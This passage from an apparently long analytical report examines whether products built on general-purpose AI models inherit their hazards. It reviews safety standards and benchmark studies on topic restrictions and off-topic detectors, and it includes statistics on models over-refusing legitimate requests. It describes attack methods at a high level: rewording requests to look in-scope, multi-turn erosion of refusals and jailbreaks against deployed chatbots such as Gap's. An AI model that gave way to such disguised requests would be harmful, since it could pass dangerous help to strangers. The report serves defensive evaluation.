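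*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) identifies a related limit in the definitions of ISO 26262. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a hazard as a potential source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. Koopman and Widen conclude that the standard rests on the implicit assumption that a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

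By these definitions, the shop's assistant would be malfunctioning if it helped someone with a pathogen, since the shop never intended that. But the coding assistant might not be malfunctioning if it produced an exploit, because its maker designed it to find flaws.

A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers part of this gap. It addresses the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns hazards that arise from an insufficient specification or inadequate technology, even when nothing has broken. A car's sensors may work exactly as designed and still fail to detect a pedestrian behind a van. Engineers look for unknown dangerous situations and reduce them until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen observe that the standard is based on the assumption that makers can develop a complete enough specification before deployment.

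That is already ambitious for public roads, even though roads don't change in response to what the engineers have tested. People who want dangerous help from an assistant can adapt to its maker's tests by trying whatever the maker left out.

Koopman and Widen also argue that a product's safety analysis must cover its limits of use. Engineers often show that a system is safe under stated conditions and rely on a person to keep it within them, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. A driverless car has no such person, so by default it must stay within the stated conditions itself, and it must respond safely if an unforeseen event forces it outside them.

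The shop's assistant is in a similar position. No employee reads each message before the model does, so the assistant has to enforce its own topic restriction. The shop therefore needs evidence that the restriction works, as it would for any other safety function. This evidence is harder to get than for a car caught in a storm, because the user may be trying to push the assistant off topic.

### How the standards treat misuse and abuse

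IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 all tell engineers to consider foreseeable misuse. According to *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025), misuse in ISO 21448 means using the system in a way its manufacturer did not intend. It is foreseeable if the manufacturer can anticipate it from what is known about the design and drivers. For example, a driver may misunderstand how much an automated system can do. In ISO 26262, the situations analysts consider include intended use and foreseeable misuse, according to *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020).

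The standards differ more on deliberate abuse:

| Standard | Main subject | Deliberate abuse |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Functional safety in general | Part of hazard identification, with further security analysis recommended |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions in road vehicles | Only the interface with cybersecurity work |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Vehicles that work as designed but are still unsafe | Out of scope |
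| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | The main subject |

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec reproduces an example from the final draft, in which a driver uses a substitute hand to fool the system that checks for hands on the steering wheel.

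The exclusion affects what engineers include in their safety arguments. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for an emergency brake that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. The case leaves out security because ISO 21448, then in development, covered foreseeable misuse but not hostile attacks. The exclusion may not be permanent, since the Serbian standards institute lists a revision of the standard that reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

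Someone who asks a furniture shop's assistant for help with a pathogen fits the description of feature abuse almost exactly. A jailbreak defeats a safety measure, as the substitute hand does. Leaving such cases out is more reasonable for a car than for a chatbot, because a steering assistant can only steer, however a driver fools it, while a general-purpose model has no comparable limit on what abuse can get it to do.

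IEC 61508 comes closer to covering the problem. It requires analysts to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action. But if they find a foreseeable security threat, the standard says only that they "should" analyse it. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*), and IEC 61508 appears to follow the same convention. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* concludes that the standard doesn't require any specific action to improve security.

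The same chapter shows why an ordinary risk estimate fails when there is an attacker. Engineers might expect from experience that a chemical reactor will overheat at most once a year. If an intruder makes it overheat every day, the reactor may wear out much sooner than planned, and the safety analysis no longer holds. One determined person could likewise invalidate an estimate of how rarely the shop's customers ask for dangerous help.

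ISO/SAE 21434 is the main standard covering deliberate attacks on cars. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports that, on cybersecurity, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers only the interface with functional safety. Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts trace *attack paths*, the series of deliberate actions that would carry out a threat. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes how they can work back from a threat to possible paths, or forward from known weaknesses to possible threats. The standard also recommends a *cybersecurity case*, an argument, supported by evidence, that the component is secure.

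This comes closest to what a product maker would need, because it starts from a person who intends harm, but it concerns attacks on the vehicle. In an inherited hazard, the user needn't damage the shop or its assistant. The assistant can give out information that someone uses against strangers while the shop's customer records and money stay safe. A shop that lists only threats to its own systems could therefore miss this hazard, however thorough the list.

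### Safety elements out of context

A provider can't analyse every product that others will build on its model. Companies that supply parts to several carmakers have a similar problem. For them, ISO 26262 defines the *safety element out of context*, a component that the supplier develops and analyses under assumed uses rather than for a particular vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* includes examples for a system, a piece of hardware and a piece of software.

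Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that a component's developers normally get its safety requirements from an analysis of the whole system. For a safety element out of context, they have to assume those requirements and the design of whatever will surround the component, then develop and test it on those assumptions. Whoever later builds the component into a vehicle must check that the assumptions are true of that vehicle.

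Šljivo and colleagues propose writing the assumptions down as *contracts*, each of which pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. As an example, they reuse software that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a preset position in two machines. Some guarantees should hold in every machine the software is for, while others depend on the machine, as when an algorithm's accuracy depends on the machine's physical properties. They stress that safety belongs to the whole system, and that careless reuse of safety evidence has proved dangerous.

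McDermid and colleagues have found this kind of analysis difficult even for an electric motor. One of them advised on a flat motor for electric vehicles. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel, or one to each front wheel and one to the rear axle. It might instead power only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one for each wheel. Losing the motor on a single wheel could pull a car to one side, while a car whose only motor is on the rear axle might just lose power. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which is harder than analysing one actual design.

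To bound these hazards, the provider of a general-purpose model would have to consider every product anyone might build with it and everything anyone might type into those products. A motor, by comparison, has perhaps four arrangements, and it only turns wheels in each of them.

A deeper problem is that the guarantee in a contract for the model may depend on how customers behave. The provider could guarantee that the model will refuse to help with weapons as long as nobody tries to get around its safeguards. The shop would then have to check that none of its customers will try, and it can't, because the person it worries about is the one who will. If the provider drops this condition, its guarantee has to cover all inputs, and nobody knows how to get the evidence to support that.

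Still, a model is in one respect easier to analyse out of context than a motor. Help with a biological weapon is about equally dangerous whichever product it comes from, so a provider can test for that ability without knowing what the products will be. McDermid and colleagues compare such tests with the analysis of a safety element out of context. A product maker can learn from the tests what could come out of the model if everything else failed, but not whether its own wrapper will stop it.

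### What a "must never" clause adds

The shop could respond by adding a line to its specification that the assistant must never help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A specification can contain prohibitions as well as tasks, and a prohibition can apply to every input, not only the intended ones. So a specification can *state* a bound on an inherited hazard, and the argument that it can't bound the hazard must rest on something else.

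Such a clause is useful because it makes a dangerous answer a defect that the shop has to fix, and it gives testers something to look for that they might otherwise have missed. It also gives the shop a reason to keep records of suspicious requests and to ask the provider for evidence about the model. Bisconti and Galisai want standards under the European Union's AI Act to work in roughly this way. Companies would declare a system's intended purpose and the unacceptable misuse they can reasonably foresee. They would include adversarial misuse in their hazard analysis and connect each hazard to a control, and each control to evidence that it works.

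That last connection is the difficult one, because no number of refusals can show that the assistant will never violate the clause, though a single dangerous answer shows that it does.

Some "never" clauses are easy to verify. Suppose the specification forbids the assistant from issuing a refund of more than £500. The model can only request a refund, and the shop's own code carries it out. A programmer can put the limit in that code, and another can check that it blocks larger refunds whatever the model writes. The clause about weapons is harder to verify because the danger is in the text itself, and no short piece of code can recognise every dangerous answer. Mathematical guarantees and separate monitors can help in some designs, but they must also be shown to work against people who try to evade them.

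If the wrapper can't guarantee the clause, the evidence has to come from the model. The most direct evidence would show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Safety researchers call this an *inability* argument, meaning an argument that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. McDermid and colleagues note that such an argument relies on trying to draw out the ability, including by fine-tuning the model, and on assessing the testers' skill. They question how strong it can be without a full understanding of the model, which they consider unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models with millions of weights.

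Bisconti and Galisai reach a similar conclusion about AI more broadly. For many systems, nobody can explain the inner workings well enough for engineers to accept the explanation as proof of safety, so companies have to build their safety case from tests, statistics and structured arguments.

The shop is less able than the provider to do even this. If it uses a closed model, it can't examine the weights, and it usually can't switch off the provider's safeguards to test what the model can do without them. When its assistant refuses a question about pathogens, the shop can't tell whether the underlying model could have answered it. Leaving every safeguard on can also hide the failure of one layer, as it did in SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

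The shop could replace "never" with a number, such as no more than one dangerous answer in a million attempts. By the rule of three, it would need three million independent tests without a failure to support that limit at 95% confidence. It would need new evidence whenever the provider changed the model, and the result wouldn't cover kinds of attack its testers hadn't included.

A clause about who may use the product is easier to verify than one about what the model will never write. If a company gives an assistant only to twenty employees who log in under their own names, it can test the login, and far fewer people might go looking for a failure. The hazard remains, because one of the twenty may look for one, and *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* notes that security experts rank insiders among the greatest threats. A furniture shop that wants its assistant to talk to the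 public can't restrict access this way.

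## How well do topic restrictions hold when they are tested?

A shop that serves the public can't choose its customers, but it can try to limit what its AI assistant will discuss. If this worked, it would be a valuable protection, because the shop wouldn't have to think of every hazard in advance. An assistant that answered only questions about furniture would refuse questions about nerve agents, even if nobody at the shop had considered that risk.

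The cheapest way to restrict an assistant's topics is to write the restriction into its instructions. A maker can also train the model to refuse questions on other subjects, or add a separate detector that checks each message. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly with harmless questions.

### Restrictions written into the instructions

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 21 assistants with specific jobs, such as helping a bank's customers, scheduling medical appointments or answering employees' questions. They defined each assistant entirely through its instructions, which gave its role, what it should and shouldn't answer, rules for resisting manipulation, a standard reply to out-of-scope questions, and examples of good answers and refusals. These instructions were fairly thorough, so if the assistants went off topic, careless instructions were probably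 not the reason.

The researchers then asked each assistant 3,351 factual exam questions from outside its subject. They asked every question twice, once plainly and once reworded by a language model to look like part of the assistant's job. A second model compared the two versions and rated 98.55% of the reworded questions as equivalent to the originals. Each assistant also received 50 questions that three people had agreed were within its subject. With Chinese and Hindi versions included, each model received more than 220,000 questions.

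To score a model, let *A* be the percentage of in-domain questions it accepts. Let *R* be the percentage of out-of-domain questions it refuses, averaged over the plain and reworded versions. The score is the *harmonic mean* of the two:

score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low. A model that answers everything and a model that refuses everything both score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give each 50.

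Qwen-3 235B, a large open-weight model, accepted 99.05% of in-domain questions in English. It refused 99.32% of the plain out-of-domain questions, but only 28.70% of the reworded ones. Therefore:

*R* = (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01

score = 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) ≈ 77.77

Qwen-3 235B had one of the better scores among open-weight models, yet it answered more than 71% of the reworded questions. A model could answer every reworded question and still score about 67 if it handled all the others perfectly. For inherited hazards, the refusal rate on reworded questions is more informative than the score, because a person seeking dangerous help has a reason to disguise the request.

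The table gives the English results for some of the open-weight models and all six closed ones.

| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.8 |
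| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| **Closed** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |

Lei and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models. Across the 12 in their main comparison, the average refusal rate in English fell from about 70% for plain questions to about 26% for reworded ones. It fell by 31 percentage points in Chinese and 25 in Hindi.

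Some models look strict because they refuse too many questions, including legitimate ones. Mistral 24B refused most of the reworded questions, but also more than a quarter of the legitimate ones, which few shops would accept. GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the legitimate questions.

The effect of *reasoning*, in which a model works through a problem before answering, is less clear than Lei and colleagues suggest. They conclude that it makes models more susceptible, especially to reworded questions. In the Qwen-3 family, reasoning did lower the average refusal rate for plain questions, from 74% to 50%. But for reworded questions, it raised Qwen-3 30B's refusal rate from 24% to 93% and lowered that of the slightly larger Qwen-3 32B from 17% to 4%. Qwen-3 30B with reasoning scored 88.6, well above the two models that the paper's summary calls the strongest. A product maker could hardly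 have predicted these results from a model's size or general ability.

### The best closed models

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than most models, and their results are the best evidence that a topic restriction in the instructions can work. These two models may be good enough for a shop that mainly wants to avoid silly conversations.

Someone who keeps trying may still get past topic restrictions. Claude Opus 4.1 answered nearly 5% of the reworded questions. If different rewordings of one question succeeded independently at that rate, about 14 attempts would give an even chance of getting an answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would take about 85. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a determined person could make either number of attempts.

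Lei and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient. When they altered an off-topic coding request further, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered it. They withheld the details for safety reasons.

All the models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published results for 2026 models, which may well do better. But the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of the same period, shows that a shop can't assume a capable model will stay on topic.

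### Why harmless questions are only partial evidence

When an assistant on a bank's website answers a history question, it breaks the bank's rule but does nothing that the model's provider trained it to avoid. If someone asks the same assistant for help with a pathogen, the model's training to refuse should also apply, and possibly a safety classifier run by the provider. OffTopicEval shows that topic restrictions sometimes fail, but not that anyone obtained dangerous help.

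Lei and colleagues go further and treat an answer to a forbidden but harmless question as a sign that the assistant has lost its other safeguards. They never asked the dangerous questions, so their results don't establish this. A model may follow a bank's topic rule loosely and still almost always refuse to discuss weapons.

The results still matter for inherited hazards because the shop's topic restriction is most useful when the provider's safeguards have failed. A restriction that most open-weight models stop following after a change of wording would add little protection then.

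Another experiment suggests that answering one out-of-domain question can make a model more likely to answer the next. The researchers used a human resources assistant, let each model answer one reworded out-of-domain question, and then asked another, either plain or reworded, in the same conversation. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain questions and from 69% to under 3% for reworded ones. Mistral 24B still refused nearly all plain questions, but its refusal rate for reworded ones fell from 93% to 29%. A maker that tests each question in a fresh conversation would miss this effect.

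Results in the same experiment varied widely between assistants. Llama-3.3 70B initially refused 69% of reworded questions as the human resources assistant, compared with an average of 4% across all 21 assistants. A shop therefore can't infer its own assistant's leak rate from a model's average.

### Reminding the model of its instructions

Lei and colleagues suspected that a user's message makes a model less likely to follow its instructions, so they tried adding a short text after each message. In one version, they told the model to return to its instructions before responding. In the other, they asked it to reduce the user's question to its simplest form and then respond. Both methods take few resources, and a product maker can use them with a closed model.

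Adding a one-sentence reminder to follow the instructions raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 53.9 to 95.0 and Qwen-3 30B's from 65.1 to 91.9. With the reminder, Llama refused 85% of reworded questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones.

The same reminder made other assistants refuse many legitimate questions. With it, Gemma-3 27B accepted 37% of legitimate questions, down from 74%, and its score fell by almost 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of reworded questions but accepted just 57% of legitimate ones. In Hindi, Mistral 24B accepted less than 20% of legitimate questions.

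Both changes helped GPT-5 less. Simplifying the question raised its refusal rate for reworded questions from 63% to 75%, and adding the reminder raised it to 73%.

The researchers also tried *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. They tested it on three smaller models in two assistants, and scores rose by about 3 to 17 points. The best setting differed between models and assistants, and finding it took a lot of computation. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a shop using a closed model doesn't have.

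A shop could reasonably try the reminders, as long as it measures how many real customers they turn away. But the rewordings in the tests were not written to defeat the reminders. The tests therefore don't show how well a reminder would work against someone who learned how it worked and wrote requests to get around it.

### Training a model to stay on topic

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, asked whether training can narrow a model more reliably than instructions. They gave models examples of requests to accept and requests to reject, and then tested them on both, as well as on kinds of request that had not appeared in training. They compared instructions alone with several additions:

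- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on correct answers to in-domain requests and a fixed refusal for the others.
- *Preference training* shows the model pairs of responses and trains it to favour the better one.
- *Circuit breakers* change how the model internally represents unwanted requests, so that its answers to them break down. Other researchers had developed the method for dangerous requests.
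- A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to accept the request. It leaves the model itself unchanged.

In one experiment, the researchers built two narrow versions of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They trained the first, which was for language tasks such as summarising articles, to reject maths and programming. They trained the second, which was for maths and programming, to reject language tasks. The table shows how often each version rejected unfamiliar off-topic requests, such as a biology question or a request for a recipe.

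| Method | Language version | Maths and programming version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 42% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28% | 52% |
| Preference training | 54% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 54% | 64% |
| Circuit breakers | 79% | 96% |
| Probe | 91% | 93% |

Instructions alone did a poor job of keeping models on topic, as OffTopicEval also found for many open-weight models. Supervised fine-tuning did even worse in the language version. The fine-tuned model rejected 95% of requests of the kinds it had seen in training, such as maths and programming, but it had not learned to refuse everything outside its job.

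This is a serious problem for a furniture shop, because the requests it most needs to block are ones it hasn't thought of. More varied examples help a lot. When Yunis and colleagues trained models to reject many kinds of request, supervised fine-tuning became one of the best methods. Circuit breakers worked better than fine-tuning when the examples varied little, but they were hard to set up, and training for slightly more or less time could change the results sharply.

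The stricter methods also had drawbacks. The probe rejected 19% of legitimate requests in the language version. Circuit breakers often worked by making the model produce nonsense. When the researchers asked one such model for a letter to its younger self, it repeated a few meaningless words. The researchers counted this as a rejection, and it does withhold the answer, but a shop would need to replace the nonsense with a polite reply.

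Training can also produce quite fine distinctions. For example, the researchers could train a model to summarise news but refuse to summarise anything else. For some tasks, 128 examples were enough. A company with a narrow product and access to a model's weights therefore has a practical way to reduce the number of off-topic answers.

The restrictions were much weaker against deliberate attacks. The researchers tried seven kinds that a user could carry out by typing into the product. Instructions alone and supervised fine-tuning did poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe resisted them better, though the probe again tended to reject legitimate requests. The paper concludes that none of the methods was "even close to perfect".

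The researchers compared the models before and after training and found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training had mostly changed how a model processed the end of a request. Circuit breakers had changed how it processed the whole request. They suggest that this explains the difference, since it may leave an attacker fewer ways to get around the new behaviour.

Yunis and colleagues published the final version of their paper in March 2026, but they used models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 8 billion weights. Results improved with size across the three models they compared, so a much larger model might do better. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied on closed models, so they could not use probes or circuit breakers, which need access to a model's internals.

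None of these methods comes with a guarantee either, though *domain certification* is meant to provide one by putting a mathematical limit on off-topic output.

### Detectors that compare a message with the product's job

A separate detector for off-topic messages works with any model, including a closed one. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes an early example. The detector takes a product's instructions and a user's message, and estimates how likely the message is to be off topic. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used it internally since September 2024.

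A new product has no real conversations to train on, so the developers used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of instructions and messages, half on topic and half off. They trained small classifiers on some of these pairs and tested them on about 17,000 others. The better classifier caught 99% of the off-topic messages (a *recall* of 0.99), and 99% of the messages it flagged were off topic (a *precision* of 0.99).

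A product maker would probably see lower precision than this, because half of the test messages were off topic. If only 100 of a shop's 10,000 messages were off topic, a detector with the same error rates would catch 99 of them, but it would also flag about 99 of the 9,900 legitimate messages. About half of the flagged messages would therefore come from ordinary customers. The shop could reduce these false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then miss more off-topic messages.

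Chua and colleagues also ran the detectors on collections of harmful requests, pairing each request with the instructions of a randomly chosen product. The detectors flagged between 74% and 99% of the requests, depending on the detector and the collection. They needed no information about what made the requests harmful, because they only had to classify them as unrelated to the product.

This is the best evidence that a topic restriction can protect against hazards its maker never considered. It is more relevant to inherited hazards than OffTopicEval's exam questions, but it measures only whether a detector flags a request, not whether the underlying model would have given dangerous help. In the best result, a detector missed about 1 harmful request in 100, and in the worst, about 1 in 4.

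Requests reworded to look in-domain would be a harder test, because the detector classifies messages by how relevant they look. The developers had also not yet extended it to multi-turn conversations, where OffTopicEval found some of the steepest drops in refusals. Even a perfect detector would not stop hazardous requests that fall within the coding assistant's domain.

### Off-topic assistants in public use

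Companies rarely publish how often their assistants go off topic, so most of the evidence about real products comes from reported incidents. These are useful as examples but don't show how common the problem is, because journalists don't report the cases where an assistant stays on topic.

In December 2025, The Information reported that a user had got the assistant on the clothing retailer Gap's website to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the start-up whose software runs the assistant, apologised to Gap. Rezolve Ai (2025), which sells a competing product, had cited the incident in a press release by 18 December.

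According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra blamed a "bad actor" who had tried to jailbreak the assistants of more than a dozen of its clients. Sierra said its abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, whose safeguards Sierra had "inadvertently misconfigured". This is the company's own account, and it would not include any attempts that its detection had missed. If this account is right, the safeguards worked for the other targeted clients, and a setup error exposed Gap.

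Some assistants answered off-topic questions without being tricked. A reporter from The Information asked the assistant of Glean, a company that makes AI search software, how much vodka to buy for a party of 20, and it recommended two to three bottles. It also answered requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. The assistant of AutoRabit, whose software helps developers manage code, gave advice on taking psilocybin mushrooms. The best models in OffTopicEval nearly always refused plain questions like these, so either these assistants used weaker models or the companies had not restricted them much.

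In March 2026 a user posted an answer from Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to a technical question about robot sensors. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* (2026) says the formula in the answer was correct. The site's own test does not fully support the headline. Its reporter got Rufus to compare two types of computer processor, arguably a fair question for a shop that sells computers, but most other attempts failed. It is also unclear which model Rufus was using. If it was one of Amazon's own, Amazon was both the model provider and the product maker.

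Later that month, CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported that Rufus was still straying from its subject. The article was mainly about screenshots in which the assistant of Chipotle, a restaurant chain, appeared to answer coding questions. Other accounts disagree about whether this happened, so the Chipotle case is too uncertain to count as evidence. V8 Global's *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake*, a blog post with unreliable dates, says that the Chipotle screenshot was doctored. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that the assistant did write code, and that Chipotle changed it after developers connected it to a coding tool.

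None of these reports describes anyone getting help with a weapon or a cyberattack. CX Foundation considers an off-topic answer a minor embarrassment at most, unless it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. It adds that answering unrelated questions could add a lot to a company's model costs, and quotes analyst Ian Jacobs, who advises companies to enforce an assistant's scope "at the product level, not just in the prompt". That is sensible advice, but a company worried only about embarrassment and running costs can stop strengthening its restrictions once casual users find the assistant too much trouble to misuse. It has little commercial reason to pay for restrictions that would also hold against someone looking for dangerous help.

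## How much of a deployed product's behaviour comes from the model?

When a product gives an answer its maker did not want, the cause may be the model, the wrapper built around it, or both. Researchers can separate the two by sending the same requests to the product and to the model alone. If the answers are similar, the wrapper made little difference.

Custom GPTs suit this test well because they differ enormously but run on only a few underlying models. Since November 2023, OpenAI has let anyone make a specialised version of ChatGPT by writing instructions, uploading documents and connecting outside services, without changing the model's weights. Makers can publish the result in OpenAI's GPT Store once it passes a review. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues) reports that people created more than three million custom GPTs in two months, and that IKEA was among the companies to adopt them.

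### 782 products and the models under them

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 custom GPTs against three of OpenAI's rules, which forbid GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, academic dishonesty or compromising other people's privacy. They found these GPTs by searching the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking", so their sample doesn't represent the store as a whole.

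For each product, GPT-4o read the title and description and wrote five direct requests to test the relevant rule. The researchers submitted these through ChatGPT's ordinary website. GPT-4o then judged each answer against a more detailed version of the rule, and the product failed if any answer violated it.

By this standard, 58.7% of the products failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic products, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. These are shares of products, not of answers. A product that broke the rules in one answer out of five on average would fail the test 67% of the time if its answers were independent.

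To find out how much of this behaviour came from the model, the researchers sent the same requests to ChatGPT running GPT-4, without a custom GPT. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets of requests.

| | GPT-4 broke policy | GPT-4 complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product broke policy** | 348 | 34 | 382 |
| **Product complied** | 14 | 292 | 306 |
| **Total** | 362 | 326 | 688 |

The product and the plain model received the same verdict in 348 + 292 = 640 cases, or 93.02%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The products broke policy in 55.5% of cases and GPT-4 in 52.6%, so if the two had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree about half the time:

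chance agreement = (0.555 × 0.526) + (0.445 × 0.474) ≈ 0.503

*Cohen's kappa* is a standard way to correct for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.930 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) ≈ 0.86

That is very high. With GPT-4o in place of GPT-4, the verdicts matched in 92.73% of cases and kappa is about 0.85.

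Removing the wrapper changed the verdict in only 48 of 688 cases. Some of those 48 changes may be unrelated to the wrapper, because a model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Determining how many would require a second run of each product.

In 34 cases only the product broke policy, and in 14 only GPT-4 did. If wrappers were as likely to improve behaviour as to worsen it, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Some makers clearly wanted the worse behaviour. Several romantic products took on the role of a partner or advertised similar chatbots elsewhere, which the plain models did not do.

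High agreement can hide differences in degree, because a product that broke the rules once and a model that broke them five times received the same verdict. Kappa also doesn't adjust for subject. Nearly all the romantic products failed and nearly all the cybersecurity ones passed, so someone who knew only a product's subject could have guessed many of the verdicts. The results are good evidence that wrappers changed little overall, but weaker evidence that the model determines which of two products on the same subject, such as two homework helpers, will break the rules.

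### An essay from a document summariser

One of the most widely used products in the study was presented as a tool for answering questions about documents and summarising them. When the researchers asked it for a university-level essay, it wrote a complete one. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the product's declared purpose mattered less than the model's general tendency to comply with requests for academic work.

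The researchers couldn't see the product's instructions, and its maker may never have told it to refuse to write essays. This failure therefore differs from those in OffTopicEval, where models ignored explicit restrictions. But many makers probably assume that a product described as a summariser will only summarise, which was not true of this one.

The low failure rate for cybersecurity products suggests that products inherit a model's safeguards along with its capabilities. Most of the refusals more plausibly came from OpenAI's training of the model than from the hobbyists and small companies that build products for the store, who are unlikely to have independently written good rules about surveillance and stolen passwords for more than nine in ten of these products. A furniture shop that uses the model also gets these safeguards without adding any of its own.

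However, a product that inherits its model's safeguards also inherits their weaknesses. Most of the cybersecurity failures involved requests that didn't make clear whether the people affected had consented. One product gave practical help with a monitoring tool when the stated purpose was legitimate, and refused when the request said that the person being watched hadn't agreed. It also helped when the request didn't mention consent. This is a smaller version of the coding assistant's problem, since the product had only the user's words to judge by.

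The five requests were also direct and did not try to get around a refusal. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tried jailbreaks on 14,904 custom GPTs and found them generally more vulnerable than the plain models, although the most resistant and the most vulnerable products reported the same underlying models. A wrapper may therefore matter more when a user attacks the product than when the user asks directly. It can weaken the model's safeguards or, if its maker is careful, apparently add to them.

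### How far the 93% can stretch

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by the standards of late 2026. A newer model would probably refuse different requests, and its products would then inherit those refusals. We can expect inheritance from new models for the same reason as from old ones, because the wrapper leaves the weights unchanged.

The AI judge is less of a concern for direct requests. A person who labelled 40 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 39. But GPT-4o wrote the requests, judged the answers and was one of the models under test, so a blind spot in GPT-4o could affect all three steps. The researchers had also planned to use indirect requests, such as ones framed as fiction, but left them out of the main study, partly because three human labellers agreed on how to label the answers hardly more often than chance.

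The study's most serious limitation as evidence about inherited hazards is its subject matter. Writing a student's essay and acting as someone's girlfriend break OpenAI's store rules, but there is little reason for the plain model to refuse either. OpenAI's rule on romance applies to products dedicated to it. The study didn't test requests for help with a pathogen or an attack on critical infrastructure, and the agreement between product and model might be higher or lower than 93% for those.

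A product maker could run a similar comparison cheaply. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing the requests and judging the answers for all 782 products. If the shop's assistant answered a request that the plain model refused, the shop would know that its own wrapper was the cause.

### Makers who want the product to misbehave

Shen and colleagues looked for makers who wanted their assistants to misbehave. Every two weeks from March 2024, their software searched the GPT Store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and recorded the results. By late October it had collected 755,297 custom GPTs.

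A language model scored each product's name, description and suggested opening questions for signs that the product broke OpenAI's rules. Two researchers then reviewed the 3,166 highest-scoring products and kept only those that both considered misused. This left 2,051, or about 1 in 370 of all the products scored. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses any product whose maker hides its purpose.

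The researchers next tested the 1,314 misused products whose makers had supplied suggested questions, by asking them those questions. The table excludes pornography and shows the six largest remaining categories for which the researchers report answer rates both with and without OpenAI's built-in tools, such as web browsing.

| Category | Misused products found | Answered without tools | Answered with built-in tools |
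|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | 77% | 82% |
| Fraud | 544 | 59% | 72% |
| Economic harm | 338 | 77% | 92% |
| Physical harm | 156 | 73% | 76% |
| Malware | 148 | 84% | 90% |
| Hate speech | 123 | 46% | 47% |

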